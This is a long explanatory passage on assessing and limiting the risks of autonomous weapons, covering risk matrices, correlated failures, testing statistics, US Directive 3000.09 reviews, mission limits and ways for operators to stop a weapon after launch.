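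The paper presents the grid as a starting point and acknowledges that critics have found faults in such matrices. The grid's bands are far too wide for estimating the risk of an unintended attack. A weapon that went wrong on one flight in six would be in the same band as one that went wrong on one flight in a million.

Assessors rate the evidence behind each probability as strong, medium or weak. An unlikely event with weak evidence can get the same risk rating as an event in the next higher probability band with strong evidence. If the testers had flown the munition only over empty desert, its risk rating would rise from low to high, which seems right for a first use near villages.

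The last step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The authors suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, *C* is how important the military benefit is in this case, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the benefit. If *I* is 4, *C* is 2 and the weights are equal, *W* is 2, and the interference outweighs the benefit. A community that gave the military benefit twice the weight of distinction would get 1, a tie. The formula can show such disagreements but can't settle them, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to define the relevant community internationally. The formula also suits proportionality, which requires weighing, better than the ban on directing attacks at civilians, which applies whatever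 the military benefit.

### Where the three methods disagree

The table applies all three methods to the munition, with major severity on the grid that Blanchard and colleagues propose.

| | MIL-STD-882E | Scharre: most unintended engagements | Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One munition | High | 1 | Low, or high with weak evidence |
| Fifty munitions | High | 50 | High |
| Fifty, with half the failure rate | Serious per hour, High per flight | 50 | High |
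| Fifty, with a recall after 12 minutes | High | About 10 | High |

The American matrix gives even one munition the top rating, so it can't show that 50 are more dangerous. It gives engineers a reason to reduce the failure rate but little reason to add a recall that works only after the first strike. With Scharre's measure, the grid reflects the number of munitions, and engineers have a reason to add the recall. They have little reason to reduce the failure rate, because the chance of at least one mistake remains above 20 per cent even if they halve that rate.

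Only the framework of Blanchard and colleagues deals explicitly with differences between the people in danger. For example, two villages may have the same population, but one may have a hospital full of patients who can't be moved. A sensible army would use the American matrix to decide which faults to fix, damage potential to decide how many munitions to launch at once, and the four determinants to decide where to use them. It would also replace the matrix's bands with much narrower ones.

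None of the methods estimates the risk of escalation. If each unintended engagement had a one-in-ten chance of provoking retaliation, the 50 munitions would carry about a 5 per cent risk of retaliation. But weapon tests cannot measure that chance, and a government that sees several strikes within an hour is more likely to think they are deliberate.

### Why failures come together

The 39 per cent figure assumes that the munitions fail independently. This is reasonable for faults such as a loose wire, but not for a flaw in software that all 50 munitions share. If low evening sun causes one of them to misidentify a bus as a tank, the others will probably do the same that evening.

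Each munition in the table has about a 1 per cent chance of failure per flight, and only the cause of failure varies. Where the cause is shared, a single condition makes all 50 munitions fail.

| Cause of failure | At least one unintended engagement | Ten or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 39% | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 |
| Half separate, half shared | 23% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
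| All shared | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

Shared failures make an accident less likely on any given day but a disaster far more likely. An army could complete dozens of operations without a mistake and then make 50 mistakes in one evening. The expected number of mistakes is the same in every row, so the average alone would not show this difference.

Scharre describes how the computers on eight American F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would react. A single outside event can also defeat several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off grid power and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

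Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, because they differ from one another. An army could give its munitions some of this variety by installing a different recogniser on half of them, so that a flaw in one recogniser would affect only half the munitions. But if two developers train their models on the same pictures, both models may have the same flaw.

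### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Assessors can rate only the hazards they have thought of, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems they will never think of every hazard. In his theory of normal accidents, a system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Systems with both properties will eventually have accidents, and nobody can reliably predict how often.

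Scharre applies this theory to autonomous weapons. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of these might never matter, but nobody can test the software in every combination of circumstances.

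Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run complex and dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of small errors, and letting the person who knows most make decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank.

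On Perrow's view, a calculated risk is probably too low because it omits interactions that nobody foresaw, so even a careful calculation is not enough to justify running a system if an accident could be catastrophic. On the Berkeley view, an estimate can be useful, but it describes a weapon together with the organisation that uses it. The contrast between the Army's Patriot crews and the Navy's Aegis crews supports this. An estimate from a unit that reports every near miss may not hold for a unit that punishes people for reporting them.

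The American space shuttle supports both sides. According to Scharre, NASA eliminated all errors from roughly 500,000 lines of shuttle code, through a labour-intensive process that he considers unfeasible for programs with millions of lines. NASA still lost two shuttles and their crews, one to faulty seals and the other to falling foam insulation.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that a system without accidents has not run long enough. The word "inevitable" also covers very different risks. An accident with a 10 per cent chance each year has an even chance of happening within about seven years, but if the yearly chance is one in a million, it takes about 690,000 years to reach even odds. A state could reasonably accept the one-in-a-million risk and refuse the 10 per cent risk.

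Even so, Perrow's warning seems more relevant to most autonomous weapons. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft thousands of times and can learn from small mistakes, but a munition crew may see few real attacks before the software changes. Also, no organisation, however reliable, can intervene once a munition is out of reach.

Better incident records would help assessors estimate the risk. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft American plan under which military and contractor personnel could report cases where an AI system caused unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it, or operated outside its approved limits. Reports of near misses would give assessors more data than fatal accidents alone, which are rare.

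Testing alone provides limited reassurance. Testers would need about 3,000 flight hours without an unintended engagement to be 95 per cent confident that such engagements occur less than once per 1,000 flight hours on average. Even then, the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

### Enemies who look for failures

Past failure rates mostly reflect accidents, whereas an enemy causes failures on purpose. Suppose a target-recognition system mistakes a certain painted pattern for a tank. If testers never encounter the pattern, their measured error rate won't include this mistake, but an enemy who discovers it could paint the pattern on old trailers and park them along a busy road to draw an attack there.

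Scharre cites research in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as familiar objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A person would be unlikely to guess which patterns do this, but an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition may be able to search for them by computer. If the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding such a pattern each month, the chance of finding one within a year is about 46 per cent. The risk therefore rises over time, even if every flight so far has gone well. The enemy can also wait to use the pattern until all 50 munitions are in the air.

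Predictable behaviour helps the commander, but an enemy can also exploit it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". If a munition always attacks the hottest vehicle in view, an enemy can light a fire in a wrecked truck near the forces that launched it. A weapon that is reliable in tests can therefore still be easy to misdirect in war, though this doesn't defeat the case for predictability that states made in Geneva.

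Two armies' weapons may also react to each other in ways that neither army intended. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the main American share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but nobody has the authority to pause a war. Armies also can't test how their weapons will interact, because enemies, like competing traders, don't show one another their algorithms.

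Some methods don't need a record of past failures. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis (2021)*, a thesis on the American risk matrix, starts from unsafe control actions, such as an attack outside the permitted area, and identifies what could lead to them. It uses the effectiveness of countermeasures instead of probability. This approach suits deliberate interference better than one based on probability, although assessors still have to imagine the scenario.

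They can also assume that the enemy has already found a flaw and estimate how much damage would follow before anyone could stop it. For the 50 munitions that cannot be recalled, the estimate is up to 50 unintended engagements, whatever the measured failure rate. A year without incidents would not justify a lower estimate, because an enemy who knows of a flaw may be saving it for an important battle.

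## Reviews, tests and limits before an attack

An estimate of risk protects nobody until someone uses it to refuse a weapon, send it back to its designers or restrict its use. If nobody can reach the weapon after launch, all of these decisions have to come earlier. The hypothetical munition that circles for up to ten hours looking for armoured vehicles would go through roughly these steps if the US Army bought it:

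| Step | Who assesses the weapon | Main evidence | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The Army and the department's engineers | Intended use, state of the technology | No lawful or feasible way to do the job |
| Approval to develop | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review | Refusal by any of the three |
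| Testing | Developers, then operational testers | Trials and simulations | Failure to meet the requirements |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Target profile, intended use, test results | A finding that the law forbids the weapon or the planned use |
| Approval to field | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | Test results, training, final legal review | Refusal by any of the three |
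| Updates | The Army and the testers | What changed, results of new tests | A change that goes beyond the earlier approval |
| Mission planning | The commander, with the operator and a legal adviser | Test report, reconnaissance | A risk that no limit reduces enough |

### Requirements that a weapon can fail

A requirement works as a safeguard only if a test can show that the weapon doesn't meet it. A requirement to "distinguish tanks reliably from civilian vehicles" is too vague to test this way. The Army could instead require that, by day and over dry farmland, the munition mistake at most 1 in 500 civilian vehicles for tanks, using a list of vehicles that includes excavators and coaches. A manufacturer whose munition exceeds this error rate would have to improve the recogniser or persuade the Army, on the record, to accept a higher rate.

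The US Department of Defense asks its head of research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the parts that do, this official and the department's AI chief work out testable requirements for applying the department's ethical principles. Directive 3000.09 lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability only as a research priority, so programmes have no general figure to meet.

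Some evidence suggests that requirements are a weak point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said that their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten from more than 300 projects can't show how common the problem is. The tenets also have only the status of a memo. But the division that helps to teach them had filled three of its ten posts by February, so project teams may have had nobody to ask.

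### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

A lawyer who reviews a rifle can concentrate on what the bullet does, because the soldier chooses where to aim. With the munition, the lawyer also has to ask whether a commander could use it and still distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles. The answer depends on test results that don't exist when the project starts. The department therefore requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding (making the weapon available for operations). By the second review, the Army has already paid for the development, which makes it harder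 for the lawyer to find the munition unlawful.

Most legal reviews of weapons are likely to reach conditional conclusions. A lawyer might approve a munition for use in open country but not in towns, or against tanks but not trucks. Crews must know these conditions, because a review of a weapon cannot settle whether a particular attack with it is lawful. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict a review was.

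Governments may also want legal reviews done quickly. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also wrote that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and that any rejection must come with a signed explanation. He later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

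Delay can kill soldiers who are under attack from drones, and ten days may be plenty to review a familiar interceptor. For a weapon that selects its own targets, whether ten days is enough depends largely on what counts as necessary information. The deadline does little harm if the lawyers can insist on both error rates and the test conditions before the ten days begin.

### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

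The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that designers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that phrase had never appeared in the department's policy.

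Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 text and objected that neither version explains which level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. A single fixed level would not suit every weapon, since a missile interceptor allows less time for judgement than a munition that searches for parked vehicles. But the department could still require each programme to record and justify the level it chooses.

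Somebody could challenge that choice during the senior review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that its target selection and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering on the review. This time the officials want results instead of plans, and they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

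Many weapons are exempt from review by these officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they attack equipment rather than people and defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for base defence, although Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need tests and a legal review. Many counter-drone weapons get only these ordinary checks, which Hegseth's memo speeds up.

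The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and doesn't require the officials to carry out the review afterwards. A waiver that expired after, say, six months would allow urgent use while still requiring a review of any weapon kept in service longer.

It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and in January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. The exemptions may have covered everything the department wanted, or the prospect of review may have discouraged programmes. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had treated the 2012 policy as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. CSIS called the process "incredibly rigorous", but since there was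 no known case by 2019, that describes the written rules more than how they are applied.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures. Under the general policy in the 2023 version, testing, training and doctrine "will provide sufficient confidence" of this. Human Rights Watch considers the new phrase weaker and counts six uses of it, against none in 2012. It also worries that, under this wording, a weapon counts as robust once a programme has carried out these measures.

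The change is incomplete, because the section on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. "Sufficient confidence" describes what tests can achieve more accurately than "ensure", since no number of trials can rule out failure, but the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. A programme could set its own figure, such as 95 per cent confidence that unintended engagements occur less than once in 1,000 flight hours.

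Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition covers force *against* such people or objects. If a munition hits a tank as intended and the blast also wrecks a village's water pump, the old wording covers the damage to the pump, while the new wording covers it only if the collateral damage exceeds what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An official told campaigners that the department had meant to broaden the definition to include anything the weapon targets by mistake. The new wording does that but excludes some accidental damage that testers would want to count.

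The department generally defends the update by saying that little has changed. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for the policy, called it "not a major policy change" and said it was meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, attributes the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer process was meant to make deployment easier. These accounts are compatible, because a programme manager who knows what the reviewers want can get a weapon approved sooner. The update also added requirements, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the one that the weapon keep to the geographical area the commander intended.

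The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September), and a review every year after that. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the new text could give more weight to either.

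Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth a week after the order that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might provoke such an incident so that the host country would restrict or withdraw American access to its bases. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If Congress passed the provision, the department could not remove it by rewriting a directive.

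There is also pressure to widen the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Software that only proposes targets to an operator doesn't currently trigger the senior review, even if the operator approves nearly all of them.

### What a clean test record proves

Gallego was particularly concerned that a new directive might compress testing. American weapons go through developmental tests, in which engineers check the design, and then operational tests in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The US Department of Defense also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour and to attack the weapon's software as a hacker would.

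If a weapon has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small *p*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 10 per cent after 30 clean trials, 1 per cent after 300, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

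The 95 per cent confidence level is the chance that the test would reject a munition that fails, on average, once in 1,000 hours. Such a munition would complete 3,000 hours without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer could take the test up to ten times, making a trivial change after each failure, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40 per cent. Reviewers therefore need to know about every attempt, including abandoned ones.

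Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition that fails once in 2,000 hours is twice as good as required but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. Even one that fails once in 10,000 hours would be rejected about a quarter of the time. Testers can instead plan a longer test that allows for some failures. About 4,700 hours with one failure, or 6,300 hours with two, support the same bound. They have to choose the length in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results are good enough will eventually approve some bad weapons.

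What the weapon encounters during testing matters more than the number of hours it flies. Suppose the munition wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and the testers fly it over a desert range where a civilian vehicle comes into view once every 100 hours. It would encounter about 30 vehicles in 3,000 hours and have a 55 per cent chance of flagging none of them. The Army could then truthfully report 3,000 flight hours without an unintended engagement. The same munition would have a 33 per cent chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle in its first hour over a road where 20 pass every hour.

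For this munition, encounters with civilian vehicles are a better unit than flight hours. The testers should also vary the conditions, since a fault that appears only in low evening light would not show up in a hundred flights on the same sunny afternoon. However, varying the conditions leaves less evidence about each one. If the testers divide 3,000 hours without a failure equally among 15 combinations of terrain and weather, each combination gets 200 hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate for any one of them is about 1.5 per cent an hour.

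Simulation allows many more trials than real flights, and the department encourages it for testing software changes. However, simulated flights only show how the munition behaves in the simulator. If the programmers left out dust, running more simulations won't show how dust affects the munition. Testers can check the simulator's accuracy by using it to predict the results of some real flights in advance, then measuring how far off the predictions were.

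### Behaviour that tests cannot reach

Some behaviour can't be tested because there are too many possible situations. Fifty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as dust, jamming or a damaged sensor, produce about a million billion combinations. A computer that simulated a million flights a second would need roughly 36 years to try each combination once. A learned recogniser makes testing harder still, because engineers can't inspect its rules to see which combinations are safe to skip.

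Other situations are too dangerous or too strange to stage in a test. Testers can ask actors to pretend to surrender, but the actors aren't wounded or terrified. Testers also can't fly the munition against the enemy's actual weapons.

Engineers can keep some control over such a weapon by adding a separate, simple mechanism to constrain the part they can't fully test. For example, a timer could cut power to the munition's fuze after two hours, regardless of the recogniser's output. The timer has few possible states, so testers can examine nearly all of them. It limits when the munition can attack but doesn't prevent mistakes in the first two hours. A boundary on the map limits where the munition can attack, but one that relies on satellite navigation may miscalculate its position under jamming.

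The argument that nobody can fully test a learning system is a serious objection to letting the munition search a populated district all day. It is much weaker against a short search of an area where reconnaissance has found only tanks, because few civilians could be harmed there whatever the recogniser does.

### Performance that decays

A weapon can also become less reliable after passing its tests, even if nobody changes the software. The enemy may repaint its tanks, snow may cover the fields, sensors may age, and farmers may buy a new model of tractor that was not in the recogniser's training data. If the rate of unintended engagements rose by 10 per cent a month, it would double in a little over seven months.

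Deterioration is harder to notice in a learned recogniser than in a radar or missile, because the munition still flies normally and its confidence scores stay high. Accident counts reveal the problem late. If the rate of unintended engagements triples from one to three per 1,000 flight hours, an army that flies 500 hours a month still has a 22 per cent chance of having none in the next month. A single-use munition that nobody can contact also destroys most of the evidence of how it performed when it explodes.

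To catch problems earlier, armies could fly an unarmed copy of the munition every week and compare what it flags with what scouts see on the ground. Before fielding a system, American officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, data and use. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

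Retraining the recogniser is the obvious remedy for decay, and the department requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI weapons on new data. But retraining produces a new version, which has not itself run for 3,000 hours without a failure.

### When a change needs a new review

The US Department of Defense requires a new senior review when changes to an approved weapon are substantial enough to take it outside the approval. The changes may be in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Extending a munition's targets from tanks to trucks would clearly require a new review. Arming a surveillance drone and letting it choose targets would also require one, unless an exemption applied. Human Rights Watch notes critics' complaints that early armed drones were not properly reviewed because they had entered service unarmed.

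Retraining the recogniser to tell excavators from tanks is a harder case because it changes the algorithm but not its purpose. Whether the existing approval still applies depends on how precisely the officials described what they were approving. An approval for "the munition" covers almost any update, while one for a numbered software version, a list of targets and a set of tested conditions covers very few.

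An update that needs no senior approval must still be tested to check that safety features work as before. If it changes how the weapon can move between operating states, such as searching, returning or landing, testers may have to repeat the operational tests for the whole weapon. For example, an update might let a returning munition attack on its way back, when previously it could only land.

An army that updated the munition every three weeks would need to keep six munitions in the air day and night to fly 3,000 hours on each version. It could save time by running recordings from earlier flights through the new software, which quickly shows whether it repeats old mistakes. The recordings can't show where the new version would have flown, so the army would still need some real flights.

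Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates seems minor compared with the one before, people may not notice that the weapon no longer resembles the one officials approved. Reviewers should compare every update with the approved version.

According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's memo bars the armed services from repeating a counter-drone safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". This prevents the Navy, for example, from needlessly redoing the Army's review. But officials often have to test a system to find out whether a change has created new risk, so the rule works only if someone runs that test first.

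An autonomous weapon may move to another theatre without any modification. In that case the commander is the main safeguard, because American commanders must use autonomous weapons in a way consistent with how the weapons were tested and approved.

### The assessment before a mission

In a hypothetical mission, a commander wants to stop 20 tanks that will probably drive through a valley between 04:00 and 06:00. The valley contains a village and a quarry. Reconnaissance suggests that about four civilian vehicles will use the road in those two hours, and then about 20 an hour for the rest of the day.

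The commander begins with the test report. The tests covered farmland at dawn. If the testers had flown the munition only over desert, the valley would be outside its operating conditions and the assessment should end there. In the tests, the munition detected 95 per cent of tanks and flagged 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and excavators often caused errors. The commander therefore excludes the quarry, as well as the village, from the search area.

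If the tanks come as expected, the munition should be able to recognise 19 of them and will probably flag none of the four civilian vehicles. The commander also has to consider the possibility that the tanks take another route, in which case everything the munition flags is a mistake. Over the full ten hours, about 164 civilian vehicles would pass, and the chance of flagging at least one is 96 per cent. Ending the search at 06:00 would reduce that chance to 8 per cent.

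Waiting until scouts have seen the tanks enter the valley would reduce the risk further and shorten the time between the last look at the valley and the last possible strike. That time is worth calculating for every mission. If the latest report is 20 minutes old at launch, the flight to the valley takes 20 minutes and the search lasts two hours, the munition could attack on information that is two hours and 40 minutes old. The commander's assessment would not include a family that left the village after the report.

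A legal adviser can help the commander weigh the remaining risk to civilians against the advantage of stopping the tanks, and the operator can point out faults that the report understates. If they can't reduce the risk enough, the commander should use a weapon that a person can steer, or not attack.

Software may increasingly do parts of this assessment. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon says in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a program proposed the search area, the duration and the number of munitions, the commander could approve all three in seconds without considering that the tanks might not be there. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance,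 told a congressional hearing in September that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, as Military Times reports. Requiring a planner to state what the munition would hit if no tanks came makes it harder to approve an attack without thinking.

### Limits on the mission

The assessment should produce mission parameters that the weapon can enforce. In the valley they might be:

- **Target types:** tanks only, although the munition can also recognise trucks.
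- **Area:** the western half of the valley, without the quarry and the village.
- **Duration:** from 04:00 to 06:00.
- **Number of attacks:** four munitions with one warhead each.

Each limit makes up for weaknesses in the others. The area and duration limits depend on the commander's estimate of the traffic, which may be wrong. The cap on attacks still applies if it is, so a shared fault can cause at most four unintended engagements. An enemy can jam the navigation that the area limit depends on, but the duration limit relies on a clock inside the munition, which is much harder to disturb.

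Limits also make an attack less effective. With four munitions, at least 16 tanks will get through unless the wrecks block the road, and a column that arrives at 06:10 will meet no munitions. An extra hour after 06:00, which commanders will be tempted to add as a margin, would bring about 20 more civilian vehicles into view, five times as many as in the two hours before.

The munition must not be able to undo these decisions. The Geneva group's draft of December 2025 would have barred the system from making significant changes itself, but engineers need to know which changes count as significant. A 200-metre detour around a storm is harmless over empty fields but could elsewhere take the munition across the edge of the village. A workable test is whether the change could endanger anyone the commander has not considered. A simpler rule would let the weapon narrow its own limits, for instance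 by ending the search early, but never widen them.

### The ICRC's further limits

The ICRC's proposed limits, no attacks on people and only on objects that are military by nature, would apply however careful the commander is.

Additional Protocol I allows an object to become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a bridge may become an objective because of its location, and a farmer's pick-up may become one because soldiers are using it. Under the ICRC's limit, only weapons whose targets a person selects could attack objects like the bridge and the pick-up. The limit suits target-recognition software, which can be trained to identify a tank by its shape but can't determine how a pick-up is being used.

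Armies that fight irregular forces have good reason to object that the limit makes autonomous weapons nearly useless against an enemy that drives pick-ups, and that it rewards fighters for using civilian vehicles. The second effect matters more, because it could endanger other drivers. However, fighters already have that incentive whenever an opponent tries to spare civilians, and the army could still attack the pick-up with a weapon that a person controls.

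The limit also doesn't prevent some errors, so commanders would still need the other limits. An armoured ambulance may look much like a troop carrier, and a tank still falls within the limit after its crew has raised a white flag.

Opponents of the rule against targeting people can argue that it is arbitrary, because the munition may kill a tank's crew but could not attack the same soldiers once they are on foot. They can add that a future machine might recognise surrender better than a frightened conscript does. Human Rights Watch points out that the 2023 US directive permits autonomous weapons that target people if they pass a senior review, and that the Defense Department can waive this review.

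The line between targeting vehicles and targeting people is easier to defend on the evidence. Testers can measure how often the munition confuses tanks, excavators and coaches, but they can't assemble a realistic sample of people who are wounded, surrendering or carrying a rifle to guard their sheep. Nobody could therefore show that a machine's error rate with people was acceptable. A state that expects such evidence one day could accept a prohibition on targeting people now, with a review date. Critics who think a machine should never decide to kill a person would reject that compromise, because their objection doesn't depend on error rates.

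### Recording the commander's instructions in advance

A commander could bring these decisions together in what Devitt calls an advance control directive, which sets out beforehand what a system may do while nobody can reach it. For the valley, the directive might contain the four limits and instructions for foreseeable problems. For example, the munition must stop searching if navigation becomes unreliable, and it must not extend the search if it has found no target by 06:00. The commander would sign the directive for one mission and one software version.

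A list of mission parameters contains only the settings, but a directive can also record the commander's reasons for them. A relief officer who takes over at 03:30 can then see that the search ends at 06:00 because of traffic, and will know not to extend it if the tanks are late. After an accident, investigators can use the record to compare what the commander expected with what the munition did.

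The comparison with patients' instructions about medical treatment is helpful but incomplete. Patients accept risks for themselves, whereas the commander accepts them largely on behalf of villagers who have no say. A doctor can also interpret a vague instruction in light of what has happened, but the munition can't interpret "avoid excessive harm". Somebody has to translate the commander's wishes into conditions its sensors can detect, and may get the translation wrong.

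Writing the instructions down can expose this problem before launch. A commander may want to add "do not attack a crew that is surrendering". If the engineers reply that the munition can't recognise surrender, the commander learns that it would continue an attack the law forbids. The commander then has to make sure surrender is very unlikely during the search or choose another weapon.

A busy headquarters might still copy yesterday's directive and change the date. As a check, staff could run the version to be signed in a simulator and show the commander a few cases, including one in which the tanks never arrive. If the simulated munition does something the commander didn't expect, the directive isn't ready to sign.

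## Stopping a weapon by human command

Circumstances can change after launch, even when a commander has written careful instructions for the attack. A bus may break down in the valley where the tanks were expected, or scouts may report that the tanks have turned back. Someone who can still communicate with the munition can stop it, but there are several ways to do this, and the wrong one can leave the danger in place or create a new one.

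### Abort, suspend, recall or deactivate

Aborting ends one attack. The munition breaks off its dive and resumes its search, so it may choose another target a minute later. Suspending temporarily forbids all attacks by one weapon or by every weapon in the operation, while the weapons keep flying and reporting. Recalling brings a weapon home or sends it to a waiting area. Deactivating prevents any further attack, and in its strictest form nobody can reverse it without physically handling the weapon.

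Aborting one attack is enough if the munition has misidentified a single vehicle. Aborts are unreliable if the recogniser is faulty, because the operator has to stop every wrong attack. An operator with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each wrong attack has only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten in a row. An operator who suspends all attacks after the first mistake doesn't have to stop the other nine.

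The stronger commands have their own drawbacks. A suspended munition burns fuel while its targets move away. A recalled one carries a live warhead towards the people who launched it, and one deactivated in the air still has to come down somewhere. A suspension can also end by accident. Patriot's standby in 2003 was in effect a suspension, and it ended this way when an officer ordered the launchers to ready. The order to resume should therefore state exactly what the weapon may do next.

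The US Department of Defense's directive sets out principles for military AI that require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Taken literally, this wording requires only one of the two abilities, but a weapon that has disengaged from one wrong target may still be faulty.

A console with a single STOP button hides these differences. For weapons that search for targets, it seems best to make "suspend all attacks" the easiest command to give. The operator can reverse it, and can give it without knowing what has gone wrong. The operator can decide on recall or deactivation later, when there is time to think. This layout would be bad for a missile defence battery under attack, because suspending attacks by mistake could lead to deaths.

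### What supervision needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives three conditions for effective intervention by a supervising operator. The operator must be continuously aware of the situation, have enough time to act, and have a working means of acting, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls on the weapon.

A supervisor can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the third. The operator of a munition with a perfect radio link and a long approach can't prevent a mistake if the camera shows only smoke. A crew that sees a mistake with a minute to spare can't correct it if the enemy is jamming the link. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold together only 73 per cent of the time.

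An operator needs some idea of what the weapon will do next, because waiting until an error is obvious may leave it too late to stop the weapon. The ICRC calls this "predictive control" and notes that it also requires a predictable environment. An operator might foresee that a munition will turn towards a quarry, but not that a coach will come round the bend.

The ICRC based these conditions partly on a meeting of independent experts in June 2018 and on experience with civilian robots, not on trials with weapon crews. All three still seem necessary, since it is hard to see how anyone could stop a weapon without them, but the ICRC doubts that they are sufficient. Apart from automation bias, it warns of a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for an attack onto the machine, which gives them less reason to stop the attack.

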